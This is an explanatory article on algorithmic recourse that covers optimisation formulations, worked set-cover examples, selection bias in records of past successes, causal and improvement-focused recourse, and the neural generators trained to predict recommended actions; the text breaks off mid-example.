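# Learning to recommend recourse from past records of people and the changes that helped them

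## Recourse and the optimisation solved for each person

Algorithmic recourse is the area of machine learning that studies what people could change to reverse an unfavourable automated decision, with loan refusals as the standard example. The decision is made by a classifier, a model that takes facts about a person, known as features, and returns one of two answers, such as approve or refuse. Recourse is a set of changes that would turn an unfavourable answer into a favourable one. The usual way to find it is to solve an optimisation problem for each refused person, searching for the easiest changes that would reverse the decision. More recent methods train a model called a generator once, on many people, and then use it to give recourse to new people without solving the problem again for each of them. The generator's training examples are often solutions to the per-person problem.

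### The refused applicant

A 28-year-old software engineer applies for a mortgage, and the bank's classifier refuses her. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to separate two questions she might ask, why the bank turned her down and what she can do to get the loan later. A counterfactual explanation answers the first by describing a changed version of her that the classifier would accept. The second calls for actions she can take, each with a cost and an effect on one or more features. Many papers treat a counterfactual explanation and recourse as the same thing, because subtracting her present features from those of the changed version gives a list of changes, but this works only if she can make each change separately.

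A person often can't directly change a feature that a model uses. She can change her bank balance directly, but her credit score changes only as a result of something else, such as paying debts on time, and her birthplace can't change at all. Some features can change in only one direction. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) gives the example of holding a PhD, which a person can gain but not lose.

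Recourse is valid if carrying it out reverses the decision. Verma, Boonsanong, Hoang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*, add that a recommendation should never change an immutable feature and should preferably change few features, since people find short explanations easier to understand. A recommended state is plausible if it resembles the states of real people in the data, but the person may still be unable to reach it. Karimi and colleagues imagine a PhD student from the Middle East who can't get a US visa for a conference. Students with the same academic record and a different birthplace probably did get one, so the changed version of the student is plausible, but the recommendation is useless because nobody can change their birthplace.

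### The general problem

Write x for the refused person's features and a for a list of changes, one entry per feature, so that x + a describes the person afterwards. Let f be the classifier, with +1 for approval. Ustun and colleagues pose the problem as:

minimise cost(a; x)

subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes feasible for this person. It allows no change to an immutable feature. For the PhD, it allows a change from no to yes, but no change for someone who already has one. The cost function must be zero when nothing changes, and a larger change must never have a lower cost than a smaller one.

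If some feasible change reverses the decision, the solver returns the one with the lowest cost. If none does, this proves that the classifier gives this person no recourse. That proof is only as reliable as A(x), since a tight enough cap on income growth would make almost anyone appear to have no recourse. Ustun and colleagues therefore advise loose bounds, so that people who would need a drastic change for approval get a high-cost solution instead of none.

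Their method covers linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and approve when the total is at least zero. They define a grid of permitted values for each changeable feature and assign a yes/no variable to each value. This turns the search into an integer program, an optimisation over whole-number variables that standard software can solve exactly. They repeat the search, ruling out each combination of features already found, to produce a list of alternatives called a flipset. In their hypothetical example, an applicant could cut her credit cards from five to three, reduce her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account. US law already requires lenders to tell people the principal reason for a refusal, and lenders could include a flipset in the same letter to show them which changes would lead to approval.

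There is no natural cost for earning more or owing less, so Ustun and colleagues measure costs by a person's place in the population. One of their cost functions is the largest percentile shift that the change requires in any feature. An optimal cost of 0.25 means that every successful action moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. Another cost function uses logarithms of the share of the population still ahead of the person, so the same shift costs more near the top. Going from the 50th to the 55th percentile costs about 0.11, and going from the 90th to the 95th costs about 0.69.

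Solving the problem for everyone a classifier refuses is also a way to audit the classifier. On data about 30,000 credit-card customers, Ustun and colleagues trained a series of models with an increasingly strong penalty on using many features. Test error hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and under the stronger penalties some customers had no recourse. They traced the lack of recourse to one immutable feature, a flag for ever having defaulted on a loan. A flag for having defaulted recently would have left those customers with recourse.

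An earlier formulation, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, has no set of feasible actions. It looks for a new point x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired score. The first term penalises missing that score and the second penalises distance from the original person. The search raises λ step by step until the score is close enough. The distance d adds up the changes in all features, each divided by how widely that feature typically varies in the data, which favours answers that alter only a few features. Nothing in the formula marks a feature as off limits. When Wachter and colleagues applied it to a model predicting law students' grades, some of the counterfactuals had black students changing their race. That is good evidence of bias in the model and no help to the student. The search can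 also stop at a merely local optimum (they restart it from random points for that reason), so a failed search doesn't prove that recourse is missing.

Another difference between distance and cost is that distance is normally the same in both directions, while cost can depend on the direction. Karimi and colleagues point out that spending $500 is easier than saving it.

### Actions that change several features at once

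Both formulations give the applicant target values for features. In *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces*, Naggita, Walter and Blum (2025) object that people don't act on features. In one of their examples, a person whose waist-to-hip ratio a classifier rates as unhealthy is told that calcium should fall from 309 to 113 milligrams, fibre should rise from 4.1 to 50.1 grams, and other nutrients should change too. The person would then have to work out which foods achieve this. Naggita and colleagues instead start from high-level actions. Each is a named step in the real world, such as eating a particular food or joining a programme, with a known cost and a known effect on several features at once.

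On the waist-to-hip data, feature-by-feature recourse required 9.1 actions on average and changed 9.1 features, while recourse made of foods required 2.1 actions and changed 15.9 features. Part of the gap in actions arises because the first method counts every feature change as a separate action. Still, people can follow a recommendation of two foods more easily than nine nutrient targets.

For a linear classifier with weights c and intercept b, the cheapest set of high-level actions solves this integer program:

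minimise Σⱼ costⱼ aⱼ

subject to c · Σⱼ aⱼ (2εⱼ − 1) vⱼ ≥ −(c · x + b) + δ, with every aⱼ and εⱼ either 0 or 1

The vector vⱼ lists what action j does to each feature, and aⱼ is 1 if the person takes it. The variable εⱼ sets the direction, 1 for adding the food and 0 for removing it. The right-hand side is the person's shortfall, which is how far the score c · x + b lies below zero, plus a small margin δ that makes the new score strictly positive.

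An action's cost doesn't depend on its direction, so the best direction is always the one that raises the score, and action j then adds a fixed amount, the absolute value of c · vⱼ. The program therefore reduces to choosing the actions that cover the shortfall at the lowest total cost. Suppose three foods raise the score by 3, 2 and 5 points and cost $2, $2 and $5. Somebody 4 points short should buy the first two for $4, while somebody 2.5 points short needs only the first.

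Two people with the same shortfall therefore have the same best foods, however different their diets are. This helps to explain why, in the waist-to-hip data, each set of foods was the best answer for 27.5 people on average, while each feature-by-feature answer belonged to only one person. The program also has no constraint that keeps the resulting diet within sensible bounds, and its solution for the person above was cream of tartar and canned tuna. Naggita and colleagues warn readers not to use these results for self-treatment.

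### When every requirement must pass

Some decisions don't add up a score. A wellness check may demand that blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and a dozen other things are all in order, and a very good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. Naggita and colleagues model this as a threshold classifier, which accepts a person only if xᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every feature i. With yes/no features and every threshold at 1, each feature is a requirement that the person either meets or fails. A high-level action is then a row of zeros and ones showing which requirements it fulfils. Taking (1,1,0,0,0) moves a person from (0,0,0,0,1) to (1,1,0,0,1). The cheapest recourse solves:

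minimise Σⱼ costⱼ aⱼ

subject to Σⱼ dⱼᵢ aⱼ + xᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every feature i, with every aⱼ either 0 or 1

where dⱼᵢ is 1 if action j fulfils requirement i. This is the weighted set cover problem, a classic of computer science: given a collection of sets with prices, buy the cheapest selection that together contains every item on a list. Here the items are the requirements the person fails and the sets are the actions. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, a doctoral thesis, keeps both this program and the linear one unchanged.

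Take four requirements, all of which a person must meet, and four actions.

| Action | Fulfils requirements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2, 3 and 4 | 6 |

Person (1,0,0,0) meets only the first requirement and needs 2, 3 and 4. Only A and D fulfil requirement 2, so any solution contains one of them. D fulfils all three missing requirements at cost 6. A fulfils 2 and 3 but not 4, which C can add at cost 2 or B at cost 4. The best solution is A and C, with a total cost of 5.

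Person (1,0,1,0) already meets requirement 3 and needs only 2 and 4. Requirement 2 still requires either A or D, so the same reasoning applies and the answer is again A and C at cost 5. A also fulfils a requirement that this person already meets, which is allowed because the constraint sets only a minimum.

Person (1,1,0,0) needs features 3 and 4. Action B provides both at a cost of 4, while A and C together cost 5 and D costs 6, so this person should take B. The first person differs from the second and from the third in only one feature, but has the same answer as the second and no action in common with the third.

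Somebody who fails requirement 1 has no recourse, because none of the four actions fulfils it. Checking whether every failed requirement is covered by some action is easy, but finding the lowest-cost cover is hard. Each action is either included or not, so four actions give 16 combinations, and the 100 actions that Naggita and colleagues created for their health-check experiment give about 10³⁰. Solvers avoid trying them all, but set cover is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every case.

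### What the solver needs

To solve either program, somebody has to supply the classifier, a complete list of actions, the effect of each action on each feature, and its cost. A mistake in any of them can change the answer. In the worked example:

- If the classifier stopped asking for requirement 4, all three people should take A alone, at cost 3.
- If action C were not on offer, person (1,0,0,0) should take D for 6.
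- If A in truth fulfilled only requirement 2, person (1,0,0,0) would spend 5 on A and C and then face a second refusal.
- If D cost 4.5 instead of 6, it would be the best choice for the first two people but not for the third.

The linear program needs the classifier's actual weights, and being able to submit cases and see the decisions is not enough. For more complicated classifiers, Ustun and colleagues suggest fitting a linear approximation around the person. This may well find recourse, but failing to find any no longer proves that none exists. Both programs with high-level actions assume that an action has the same effect on everybody and that the order of actions doesn't matter. Naggita and colleagues name uncertain effects and ordered sequences as extensions they have not covered.

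Each person's problem has to be solved separately because it depends on x. In the general version, x affects the feasible set, the cost and the condition for approval. In the linear program it determines the shortfall, and in the set cover it determines which requirements are unmet. With four requirements there are only 15 ways to be refused, few enough to solve in advance and look up. With the 16 yes/no features of the health check there are 65,535, and with 100 features there are far too many to list. A generator instead learns from a sample of solved cases and predicts solutions for the rest.

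## Where the pairs of people and recourse come from

A generator learns from pairs, each made up of a refused person's features and the recourse that goes with them. Somebody has to supply the recourse. One way is to run the solver on a sample of refused people and keep its answers. Another is to look up what real people did after a refusal and whether it worked. Naggita and colleagues suggest that a generator could learn from real records, such as those of health interventions or of school counsellors' successful college recommendations. In their own experiments, however, they made every pair with a solver. (Some other generators need no recorded recourse and learn from ordinary data on accepted and refused people.)

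### Pairs made by a solver

Naggita and colleagues took most of their people from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. They built two datasets from the years between 1999 and the pandemic, one of 50,918 adults with a recorded body-mass index and one of 9,120 people with a recorded waist-to-hip ratio. The features are gender, age, race and the intake of 19 nutrients (20 in the waist-to-hip data). They used the body measurement to label each person healthy or unhealthy and then left it out of the features, so a classifier has to predict the label from diet and demographics. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 80% of the people. On the other 20%, its accuracy was 72.78% for body mass and 85.18% for waist-to-hip ratio.

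The actions are foods. A US Department of Agriculture database lists the nutrients in 3,901 food items, and the cost of each item is either its price or its calories. Prices were available for 3,871 foods and calorie counts for 3,125, and a food without a recorded cost could not serve as an action. The linear program for high-level actions was solved twice for each person the classifier had rated unhealthy, once with each cost.

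The recourse paired with a person could depend on whether it was chosen to minimise price or calories. For one person, the cheapest recourse was to eat cream of tartar and canned tuna, at $4.01, but the recourse with the fewest calories was cream of tartar and raw endive. The features and the classifier are the same in both cases, so generators trained on the two sets of pairs would learn different answers.

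The remaining people come from another US health survey, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, which had 253,680 rows. Naggita and colleagues turned 16 of its questions into yes/no requirements and counted a person as healthy only if all 16 answers were yes. Only 8,392 people passed. Many of those who failed had identical answers, and removing the duplicates left 13,799 different profiles. Removing them makes the test fair, because no test profile also appears in the training data. It also gives common and rare profiles the same weight, whereas real records would contain the common ones many times.

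Naggita and colleagues had no list of real actions for this survey, so they generated 100. Each action fulfils each of the 16 requirements with probability 0.5. Each requirement has a random cost, and an action's cost is the sum of the costs of the requirements it fulfils. A combined programme therefore never costs less than its parts, and the solver only has to avoid the cost of requirements that the person already meets or that another chosen action also fulfils. They also treated all 16 features as changeable, including having had no stroke and having no coronary heart disease, although no programme can undo a stroke.

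| People | Actions | Cost | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body-mass data | 3,871 foods | price | 40,692 | 10,167 |
| Body-mass data | 3,125 foods | calories | 40,692 | 10,167 |
| Waist-to-hip data | 3,871 foods | price | 6,387 | 1,603 |
| Waist-to-hip data | 3,125 foods | calories | 6,387 | 1,603 |
| Health survey | 100 random actions | random | 11,039 | 2,760 |

Naggita and colleagues derived 30 datasets from these five. They first made a second version of each, in which a single identifier replaces the whole set of recommended actions. They then made three versions of each of the resulting ten datasets: one with all the pairs, one with only the recourse shared by more than 10 people, and one with only the recourse shared by more than 40. They call these datasets semi-synthetic because the people are real and the recourse is computed.

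Another 34 datasets are fully synthetic, with both people and actions generated at random. The main ones have 20, 50 or 100 yes/no features, and a person meets each requirement with probability 0.68. They contain 71,125, 98,966 and 99,728 pairs, respectively. People need more actions when the list of requirements is longer. With 20 features, a third of people needed one action and only 3.6% needed three. With 100 features, everyone needed more than one, and 54% needed three.

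Combining the three sizes, three sharing thresholds and three ways of writing down the recourse gives 27 datasets. The recourse is written as the full effect of every action, a list of action names, or one identifier for the whole set. Five more datasets change which features the classifier checks, and two limit which actions different groups of people can use.

### What the solver already knew

Naggita and colleagues had everything the solver needs to compute these labels, including the classifier and the costs. Their experiments therefore show that a neural network can imitate a solver, often with more than 90% accuracy, but do not test whether a generator can learn from real histories.

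This matters because the proposed uses include cases where nobody can query the classifier or list the costs. In the experiments, the generator has no access to the classifier, and in the datasets with only action names or identifiers, it also has no information about what the actions do. The solver needed all of this information to make the training pairs. The experiments show that a generator can learn from good labels without having the information itself, but a school counsellor's files might not contain labels that good.

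Solver-made pairs are also much tidier than records of real people could be. The recommended actions always work, and everyone completes them. Each person has a single lowest-cost answer because Naggita and colleagues discarded the rare ties. Naggita's thesis, published a year after the paper, uses the same kinds of semi-synthetic and synthetic pairs.

### Learning from what people did

Suppose instead that the pairs come from records of real people. In the earlier worked example, the lowest-cost recourse for person (1,0,0,0) was actions A and C, at a total cost of 5. A real person in this position may have heard only of action D, taken it at a cost of 6, and passed. The record is accurate and the recourse was valid, but it wasn't the lowest-cost one. A generator trained on many such records will recommend D. If nobody in the records ever combined A and C, more records of the same kind won't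 correct this.

Records of successes can also favour an action that rarely works. Suppose a bank refuses 110 applicants. A hundred of them take a budgeting course, and 20 of those get the loan when they reapply. The other 10 join a debt-repayment plan, and 9 of them get the loan. The course worked for 20% of the people who tried it and the plan for 90%, but a file of successes has 20 entries for the course and only 9 for the plan. A generator that predicts the most common entry will recommend the course.

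The file leaves out the 80 people who took the course and failed again, so the bank couldn't detect the mistake from it. A file of a counsellor's successful college recommendations would leave out failures in the same way. If the bank also records failures, it can compare the success rates. Ten people is a small sample, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance alone. The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98% for the plan and about 13% to 29% for the course.

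Even then, the people who joined the plan may have been different from the start. The same totals could come from these groups:

| Applicants | Took the course | Joined the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly qualified the first time | 9 of 10 approved | 9 of 10 approved |
| Far from qualifying | 11 of 90 approved | nobody tried it |

Among people who nearly qualified, the course and the plan did equally well. The plan's 90% success rate reflects who joined it. The records contain no evidence about how the plan works for people far from qualifying, but a generator trained on the totals would still recommend it to them with high confidence.

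The bank can correct for this if its records include how close each applicant was to qualifying, but not if the difference is something it didn't record, such as a parent's help in paying off the debt.

Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, state the conditions for such a correction. Whether a person acts must depend only on features in the records, and every kind of refused person must have some chance of acting and some chance of not acting. Under these conditions, an analyst can weight the records to stand in for everyone the classifier refused. If one in ten people with a certain profile acted, the record of each person who acted counts ten times. The method fails for the people in the table who are far from qualifying, because none of them joined the plan and so there are no records to weight. Plečko and colleagues leave cases where acting depends on something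 outside the records for future work.

### Whether the action made the difference

A person can do what the record says, succeed, and owe the success to something else. Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with a student who fails an exam and retakes it two weeks later after going to office hours. In their model the score is

T = X + 2U₁ − U₂ + U₃

where X is 1 if the student went to office hours and 0 if not. U₁ is ability, U₂ is stress and U₃ is sleep, all of them random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The pass mark is 1. On the second attempt the student's ability is the same, but stress and sleep are drawn again.

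Plečko and colleagues calculate that a student who skipped office hours and scored 0 has a 50% chance of passing the retake after going to office hours. Under the same model, this student has a 29% chance of passing without going, thanks to lower stress or better sleep. So about 58% of the passes among such students who went to office hours would have happened anyway, but someone using a file of only successes would credit office hours with all of them. Measuring what office hours add also requires records of students who retook the exam without going.

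Plečko and colleagues use the name recourse data for records of the same person before and after acting. Such records can only come from people the classifier refused, since accepted people have no reason to act, and this skews the sample. For example, people who fail an exam are more likely than others to have had a bad day, and many of them will do better next time whatever they do.

Knowledge about first attempts may also not apply to later ones. Students may be more anxious at a retake, or better at the test because they have practised on it. Plečko and colleagues define post-recourse stability as the condition that a person's lasting traits stay the same and the changeable circumstances follow the same distribution as before. If it holds, ordinary data on first attempts can help to predict what happens after recourse, though the analyst must still assume how closely a person's first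 and second results are related. Otherwise, the analyst needs before-and-after records.

Researchers can also use such records to test whether stability holds. Plečko and colleagues tried this on simulated people modelled on a dataset of 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after records, their statistical test usually detected violations of stability that they had created by making people's circumstances systematically better after recourse. When the test's assumptions held, it raised false alarms at about the intended rate.

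Good records would be better than a solver in one respect, because whoever lists an action's effects for the solver may overlook some of them. Plečko and colleagues imagine a lender that approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 would need 0.5 more income if their spending stayed the same. But people often spend more when they earn more. If spending rises by α for every extra unit of income, the applicant needs 0.5/(1 − α) more, which is 1 when α is a half. If α is 1 or more, no rise in income is enough. Records of people whose income went up would show their spending going up too, and a generator trained on them could learn the larger figure without anybody specifying α.

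### Changing the prediction and improving the outcome

All these examples count a person as successful once the decision changes. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's prediction, from improvement, a change in the real-world state the model predicts. If a lender's model predicts whether an applicant will repay, improvement means becoming more likely to repay. Counterfactual explanations and most earlier recourse methods aim only at acceptance.

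Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit-card accounts, which raises an applicant's credit score without making them better at repaying. If many people do this, the lender's predictions get worse, the lender retrains the model, and the advice stops working. Changing to a better-paid job, an example in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), raises both the score and the person's ability to repay.

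A file that records only approvals would list both opening accounts and finding a better job as successful recourse. If opening accounts is easier, it may well be the more common entry, and the generator will recommend it. To tell the two apart, the lender would have to record whether each person later repaid, which can take decades for a mortgage. The lender would also face the earlier problem of deciding whether the action made the difference.

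Avasarala and colleagues make the distinction explicit by separating each action's effect on the person's features from its effect on the true outcome. For a dummy account, the effect on the outcome is zero. Solver-made pairs contain only the effect on features, because changing the features is enough to cross the classifier's boundary. Working out the effect on the outcome requires a causal model of how features influence each other and the outcome. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), which considers acceptance-focused and improvement-focused methods together, assumes such a model throughout.

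The food recommendations show how much a prediction can differ from an outcome. The classifier learned from a survey which diets go together with which waist-to-hip ratios. Adding cream of tartar and canned tuna moves a person's nutrient totals to the healthy side of the classifier's boundary. No participant ate the recommended foods, and crossing the boundary is no evidence that eating them would change anyone's waist or hips.

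Naggita and colleagues report that foods score much higher than feature-by-feature recourse on a measure they call improvement. In the waist-to-hip data, foods average 12,765 and feature changes average 4,485. They define improvement as ‖x′ − x‖, the distance between the person's features before and after, so an equally large change in a harmful direction would score just as high. Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, try to keep a distance of this sort small.

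For the person told to eat cream of tartar and tuna, the distance is 16,683, more than twelve times the largest number in that person's original diet, which was 1,326 milligrams of sodium. Cream of tartar is a potassium salt, and potassium is recorded in milligrams, so most of the distance is probably potassium. A very large dose of potassium is dangerous, but it counts as a very large improvement on this measure.

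More than 2,700 of the body-mass test pairs also belong to people whose body-mass index was already healthy. The classifier must have predicted that at least 10,167 of the 10,184 people in the test set were unhealthy, since that many have a recourse, but it was right about only 72.78% of the test set. The solver therefore found food recommendations for people who had no unhealthy body-mass index to improve. Their pairs are correct for training a generator to imitate the solver, but they aren't useful as health advice. Naggita's thesis treats gaming and genuine improvement in separate chapters on how to design the classifier.

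### The search for real records

A literature search found no study that trained a generator on records of real people who received recourse and acted on it. Plečko and colleagues, who describe their work as the first on learning from recourse data, simulate their before-and-after records. In *Follow the Herd*, Madaan and Bedathur (2026) learn from year-to-year changes in people's features, without recourse labels. All their histories are wholly or partly artificial. Avasarala and colleagues use real credit data but use a formula to calculate how people would respond.

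Lenders may have records closer to these pairs. Plečko and colleagues cite research by Caglayan and colleagues on people who apply repeatedly for consumer loans. A lender that keeps such applications would have a person's features and the decision at each of two dates. It might not know what the person did in between, and it would have no second record for people who gave up or went to another bank.

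Naggita and colleagues acknowledge that historical pairs may be hard to obtain. One remedy they propose for future work is federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their files. This could help hospitals or schools that can't share personal records, but it would not supply missing records of failures or show which actions caused the successes.

They also warn that historical pairs may contain biases that a generator would pass on or make worse. One of their synthetic datasets shows how this could happen, although they built it to study unequal access to actions. It has five groups of people, each with its own actions. An action fulfils each requirement with probability 0.4 in the least fortunate group and 0.8 in the most fortunate. About 36% of the least fortunate group needed three actions and fewer than 10% needed only one, while practically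 everyone in the most fortunate group needed only one.

The solver's answers and the labels are the best available to the first group. But if that group later gained access to the better actions, a generator trained on the old pairs would keep recommending the old actions. Real records would have the same problem. If counsellors had mostly sent students from poorer schools to less selective colleges, a generator trained on their successful recommendations would recommend less selective colleges to the next student from such a school, even one who could have got into a more selective college.

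## Predicting the best actions from past pairs

Given records of refused people and the lowest-cost recourse for each, finding recourse for a new person becomes an ordinary prediction problem, with the person's features as input and recourse as output. Naggita and colleagues train three neural networks to do this. One scores every available action, one outputs the effect of each action it recommends, and one picks a package of actions from a numbered list.

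The earlier example with four requirements has few enough pairs to list. Action A fulfils requirements 2 and 3 and has a cost of 3. B fulfils requirements 3 and 4 at a cost of 4, C fulfils requirement 4 at a cost of 2, and D fulfils requirements 2, 3 and 4 at a cost of 6. Seven kinds of people meet requirement 1 but fail at least one of the others.

| Person | Missing requirements | Cheapest package | Cost |
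|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1,1) | 2 | A | 3 |
| (1,1,0,1) | 3 | A | 3 |
| (1,0,0,1) | 2 and 3 | A | 3 |
| (1,1,1,0) | 4 | C | 2 |
| (1,1,0,0) | 3 and 4 | B | 4 |
| (1,0,1,0) | 2 and 4 | A and C | 5 |
| (1,0,0,0) | 2, 3 and 4 | A and C | 5 |

### One output per action

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the recorded answers.

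The per-action generator takes a person's features and returns one number between 0 and 1 for each action, the estimated probability that the action belongs in that person's package. For the body-mass data with food prices, that means 3,871 outputs, one per food. A cut-off, usually one half, turns the probabilities into a list of actions. The loss is

L = −(1/M) Σₘ Σⱼ [aⱼₘ log âⱼₘ + (1 − aⱼₘ) log(1 − âⱼₘ)]

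where M is the number of training pairs, aⱼₘ is 1 if person m's recorded package contains action j and 0 if it doesn't, and âⱼₘ is the network's output. This is called binary cross-entropy. For person (1,0,0,0), the recorded package is A and C. If the network's outputs for A, B, C and D are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, this person adds 0.94 to the sum. If the output for C were 0.05 instead of 0.6, the person would add 3.43, because the logarithm punishes confident mistakes heavily.

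The network has three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 2,000 neurons each. With 3,871 foods, it has nearly 16 million weights, almost 400 times the number of training pairs in the body-mass data, so it could memorise the pairs. Naggita and colleagues use several standard remedies, including a penalty on large weights and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. They also stop training after 300 passes through the data without improvement and restore the best weights.

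Another difficulty is that almost every correct output is 0. The average package in the waist-to-hip data contains 2.1 foods out of thousands. A network that returned 0 for every food would get more than 99.9% of its outputs right and never recommend anything. Naggita and colleagues therefore train with a modified loss:

p L + α (1/M) Σₘ ‖âₘ − aₘ‖₁

The second term sums the absolute differences between outputs and recorded answers, and p and α are small constants, each 0.05, 0.07 or 0.1. The paper introduces p to weight each person's contribution. As written, though, p multiplies all of L, so it can only set the balance between the two terms and doesn't make a missed food count for more than a wrongly added one.

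Predicting a set of labels for each case is called multi-label classification, and there are two common ways to score it. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) describes the Hamming loss as the percentage of individual labels that are wrong, and the subset 0/1 loss as the percentage of cases with at least one wrong label. The network that recommends nothing has a very low Hamming loss, but its subset 0/1 loss is 100% because it gets at least one label wrong for every person.

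The choice matters because a separate probability for each action is enough to minimise the Hamming loss, whereas *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) explains that minimising the subset 0/1 loss may require the probabilities of whole combinations. Suppose a counsellor's file contains ten successful people with the profile (1,0,0,0). Four of them took D, three took A and B, and three took A and C. Action A appears in 60% of these records, D in 40%, and B and C in 30% each. With a cut-off of one half, a per-action generator that has learned these figures perfectly will recommend A alone. Nobody in the file took A alone, and the recommendation fails because A doesn't fulfil requirement 4.

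The problem can't arise in this form with pairs made by a solver, because the solver gives everyone with the same profile the same package, so a well-trained network's outputs should all be close to 0 or 1. The problem could be common in real records, where people with the same profile did different things.

### Writing out the actions

For data with yes/no requirements, Naggita and colleagues use an encoder-decoder network. The encoder turns the person's features into an internal list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list into the output. The output has one row for each recommended action and one column for each feature, with a 1 wherever the action fulfils a requirement. For person (1,0,0,0), the correct output has the rows (0,1,1,0) for action A and (0,0,0,1) for action C.

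The loss is either binary cross-entropy over all these entries or the mean squared error, the average squared gap between output and answer. If the network returns (0.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2) for the row of A, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.0625. The output still rounds to A. If the third number were 0.4, it would round to (0,1,0,0), which is not an available action. Somebody with the list of actions could replace it with the closest one, which here is A, since (0,1,0,0) differs from A in one place and from D in two. With a hundred similar programmes, though, the closest action could well be wrong.

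A package is correct only if every entry is correct, and larger packages have more entries. Three actions on 20 features make 60 entries, and three actions on 100 features make 300. If each entry were correct 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the whole package would be correct 94% of the time with 60 entries and 74% with 300. Errors in a real network aren't independent, so these figures only show the direction of the effect. The actions in a package also have no natural order. Listing C before A gives the same recourse but different rows, so a loss that compares entries one by one needs training data that lists actions in a fixed order.

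In return, the output includes the effect of the advice. A person who has never heard of programme A can see from its row that requirements 2 and 3 have to be fulfilled. This requires training records that include what each action did, which a counsellor's file might not.

### Choosing a whole package

The identifier generator needs the least information. Each distinct package in the data gets a number, and the network learns which number goes with which features. The package might be "the programme that Mrs Lee recommends", with no record of its parts. The network has one output for each of the K packages in the data, and the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is

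L = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ aₖₘ log âₖₘ

where aₖₘ is 1 if package k is the one recorded for person m. Only one term per person is different from zero, so the loss is just the average of −log of the probability given to the correct package. In the example K is 4, for A, B, C and "A and C". The network treats "A and C" as a separate answer that has nothing in common with A.

Naggita and colleagues adjusted the settings to each dataset. These are their typical values:

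| Generator | Layers | Pairs per training step | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action | 3 hidden, 2,000 neurons each | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Encoder-decoder | 3 in total | 128 | 500 |
| Identifier | 2 hidden, 2,000 neurons each | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Optimisation researchers had already used the same idea to solve integer programs faster. *Online Mixed-Integer Optimization in Milliseconds* (2019) describes solving a program many times with different inputs, giving each distinct optimal strategy a class label, and training a network to predict the label. Predicting the strategy replaces the hardest part of the calculation. The owner of such a program can use it to check the prediction, which an organisation with only a file of identifiers can't do.

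The generators also differ in whether they can recommend a package missing from the training pairs. The per-action generator can, by combining actions that never occurred together in the records. The encoder-decoder can even write out an action that doesn't exist. The identifier generator can only choose from its list, which limits it severely when there are many features.

### Copying the nearest people

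Naggita and colleagues compare the identifier generator with a much simpler baseline that involves no training. For a new person, the baseline counts the yes/no features on which that person differs from each person in the training data (the Hamming distance). It then recommends the most common package among the people with the smallest counts. Naggita and colleagues use the nearest 5 people when there are 20 features, 10 when there are 50, and 15 when there are 100.

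In the example, suppose person (1,0,0,1) is new and the other six people are in the file. Three of them differ from the new person in one feature. People (1,1,0,1) and (1,0,1,1) should take A, and (1,0,0,0) should take A and C. The majority vote is A, which is correct. Suppose instead that (1,1,0,0) is the new person. The three nearest people are (1,1,1,0), (1,1,0,1) and (1,0,0,0), and their packages are C, A, and "A and C". The correct package is B, which no vote could have produced because nobody else in the file has it.

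The baseline also treats all features as equally important. In some of the synthetic datasets, the classifier uses only 5 of the 20 features. The other 15 have no effect on anyone's recourse, but they make up most of the distance. A trained network can learn to ignore them.

With more features, a new person's closest match in the past records is less similar to them. In the synthetic data, where features are independent, one can calculate that a typical new person differs from their closest match in about 1 feature out of 20, 8 out of 50, and 24 out of 100. Someone who differs in 24 features may well need different actions. Real people's features are correlated (people who exercise are less likely to have trouble walking), so their closest matches would probably differ in fewer features.

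### Recourse as a policy

Naggita and colleagues note that this can also be viewed as learning an optimal policy for a family of large but deterministic Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process models something that is always in one of several states. Each action moves it to another state and brings a reward or penalty, and the result depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. *SafeAR* (2023) defines a recourse policy in the same way, as a rule for how a person should act at each stage on the way to a favourable decision.

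In the example, the state is the list of requirements a person meets, and the process ends when all four are met. Let V be the lowest cost of getting from a state to acceptance. It is 2 for (1,1,1,0) and 3 for (1,0,0,1), as in the table. A person at (1,0,0,0) has four possible first steps:

- A costs 3 and leads to (1,1,1,0), which makes 3 + 2 = 5.
- B costs 4 and leads to (1,0,1,1), which makes 4 + 3 = 7.
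- C costs 2 and leads to (1,0,0,1), which makes 2 + 3 = 5.
- D costs 6 and leads straight to acceptance.

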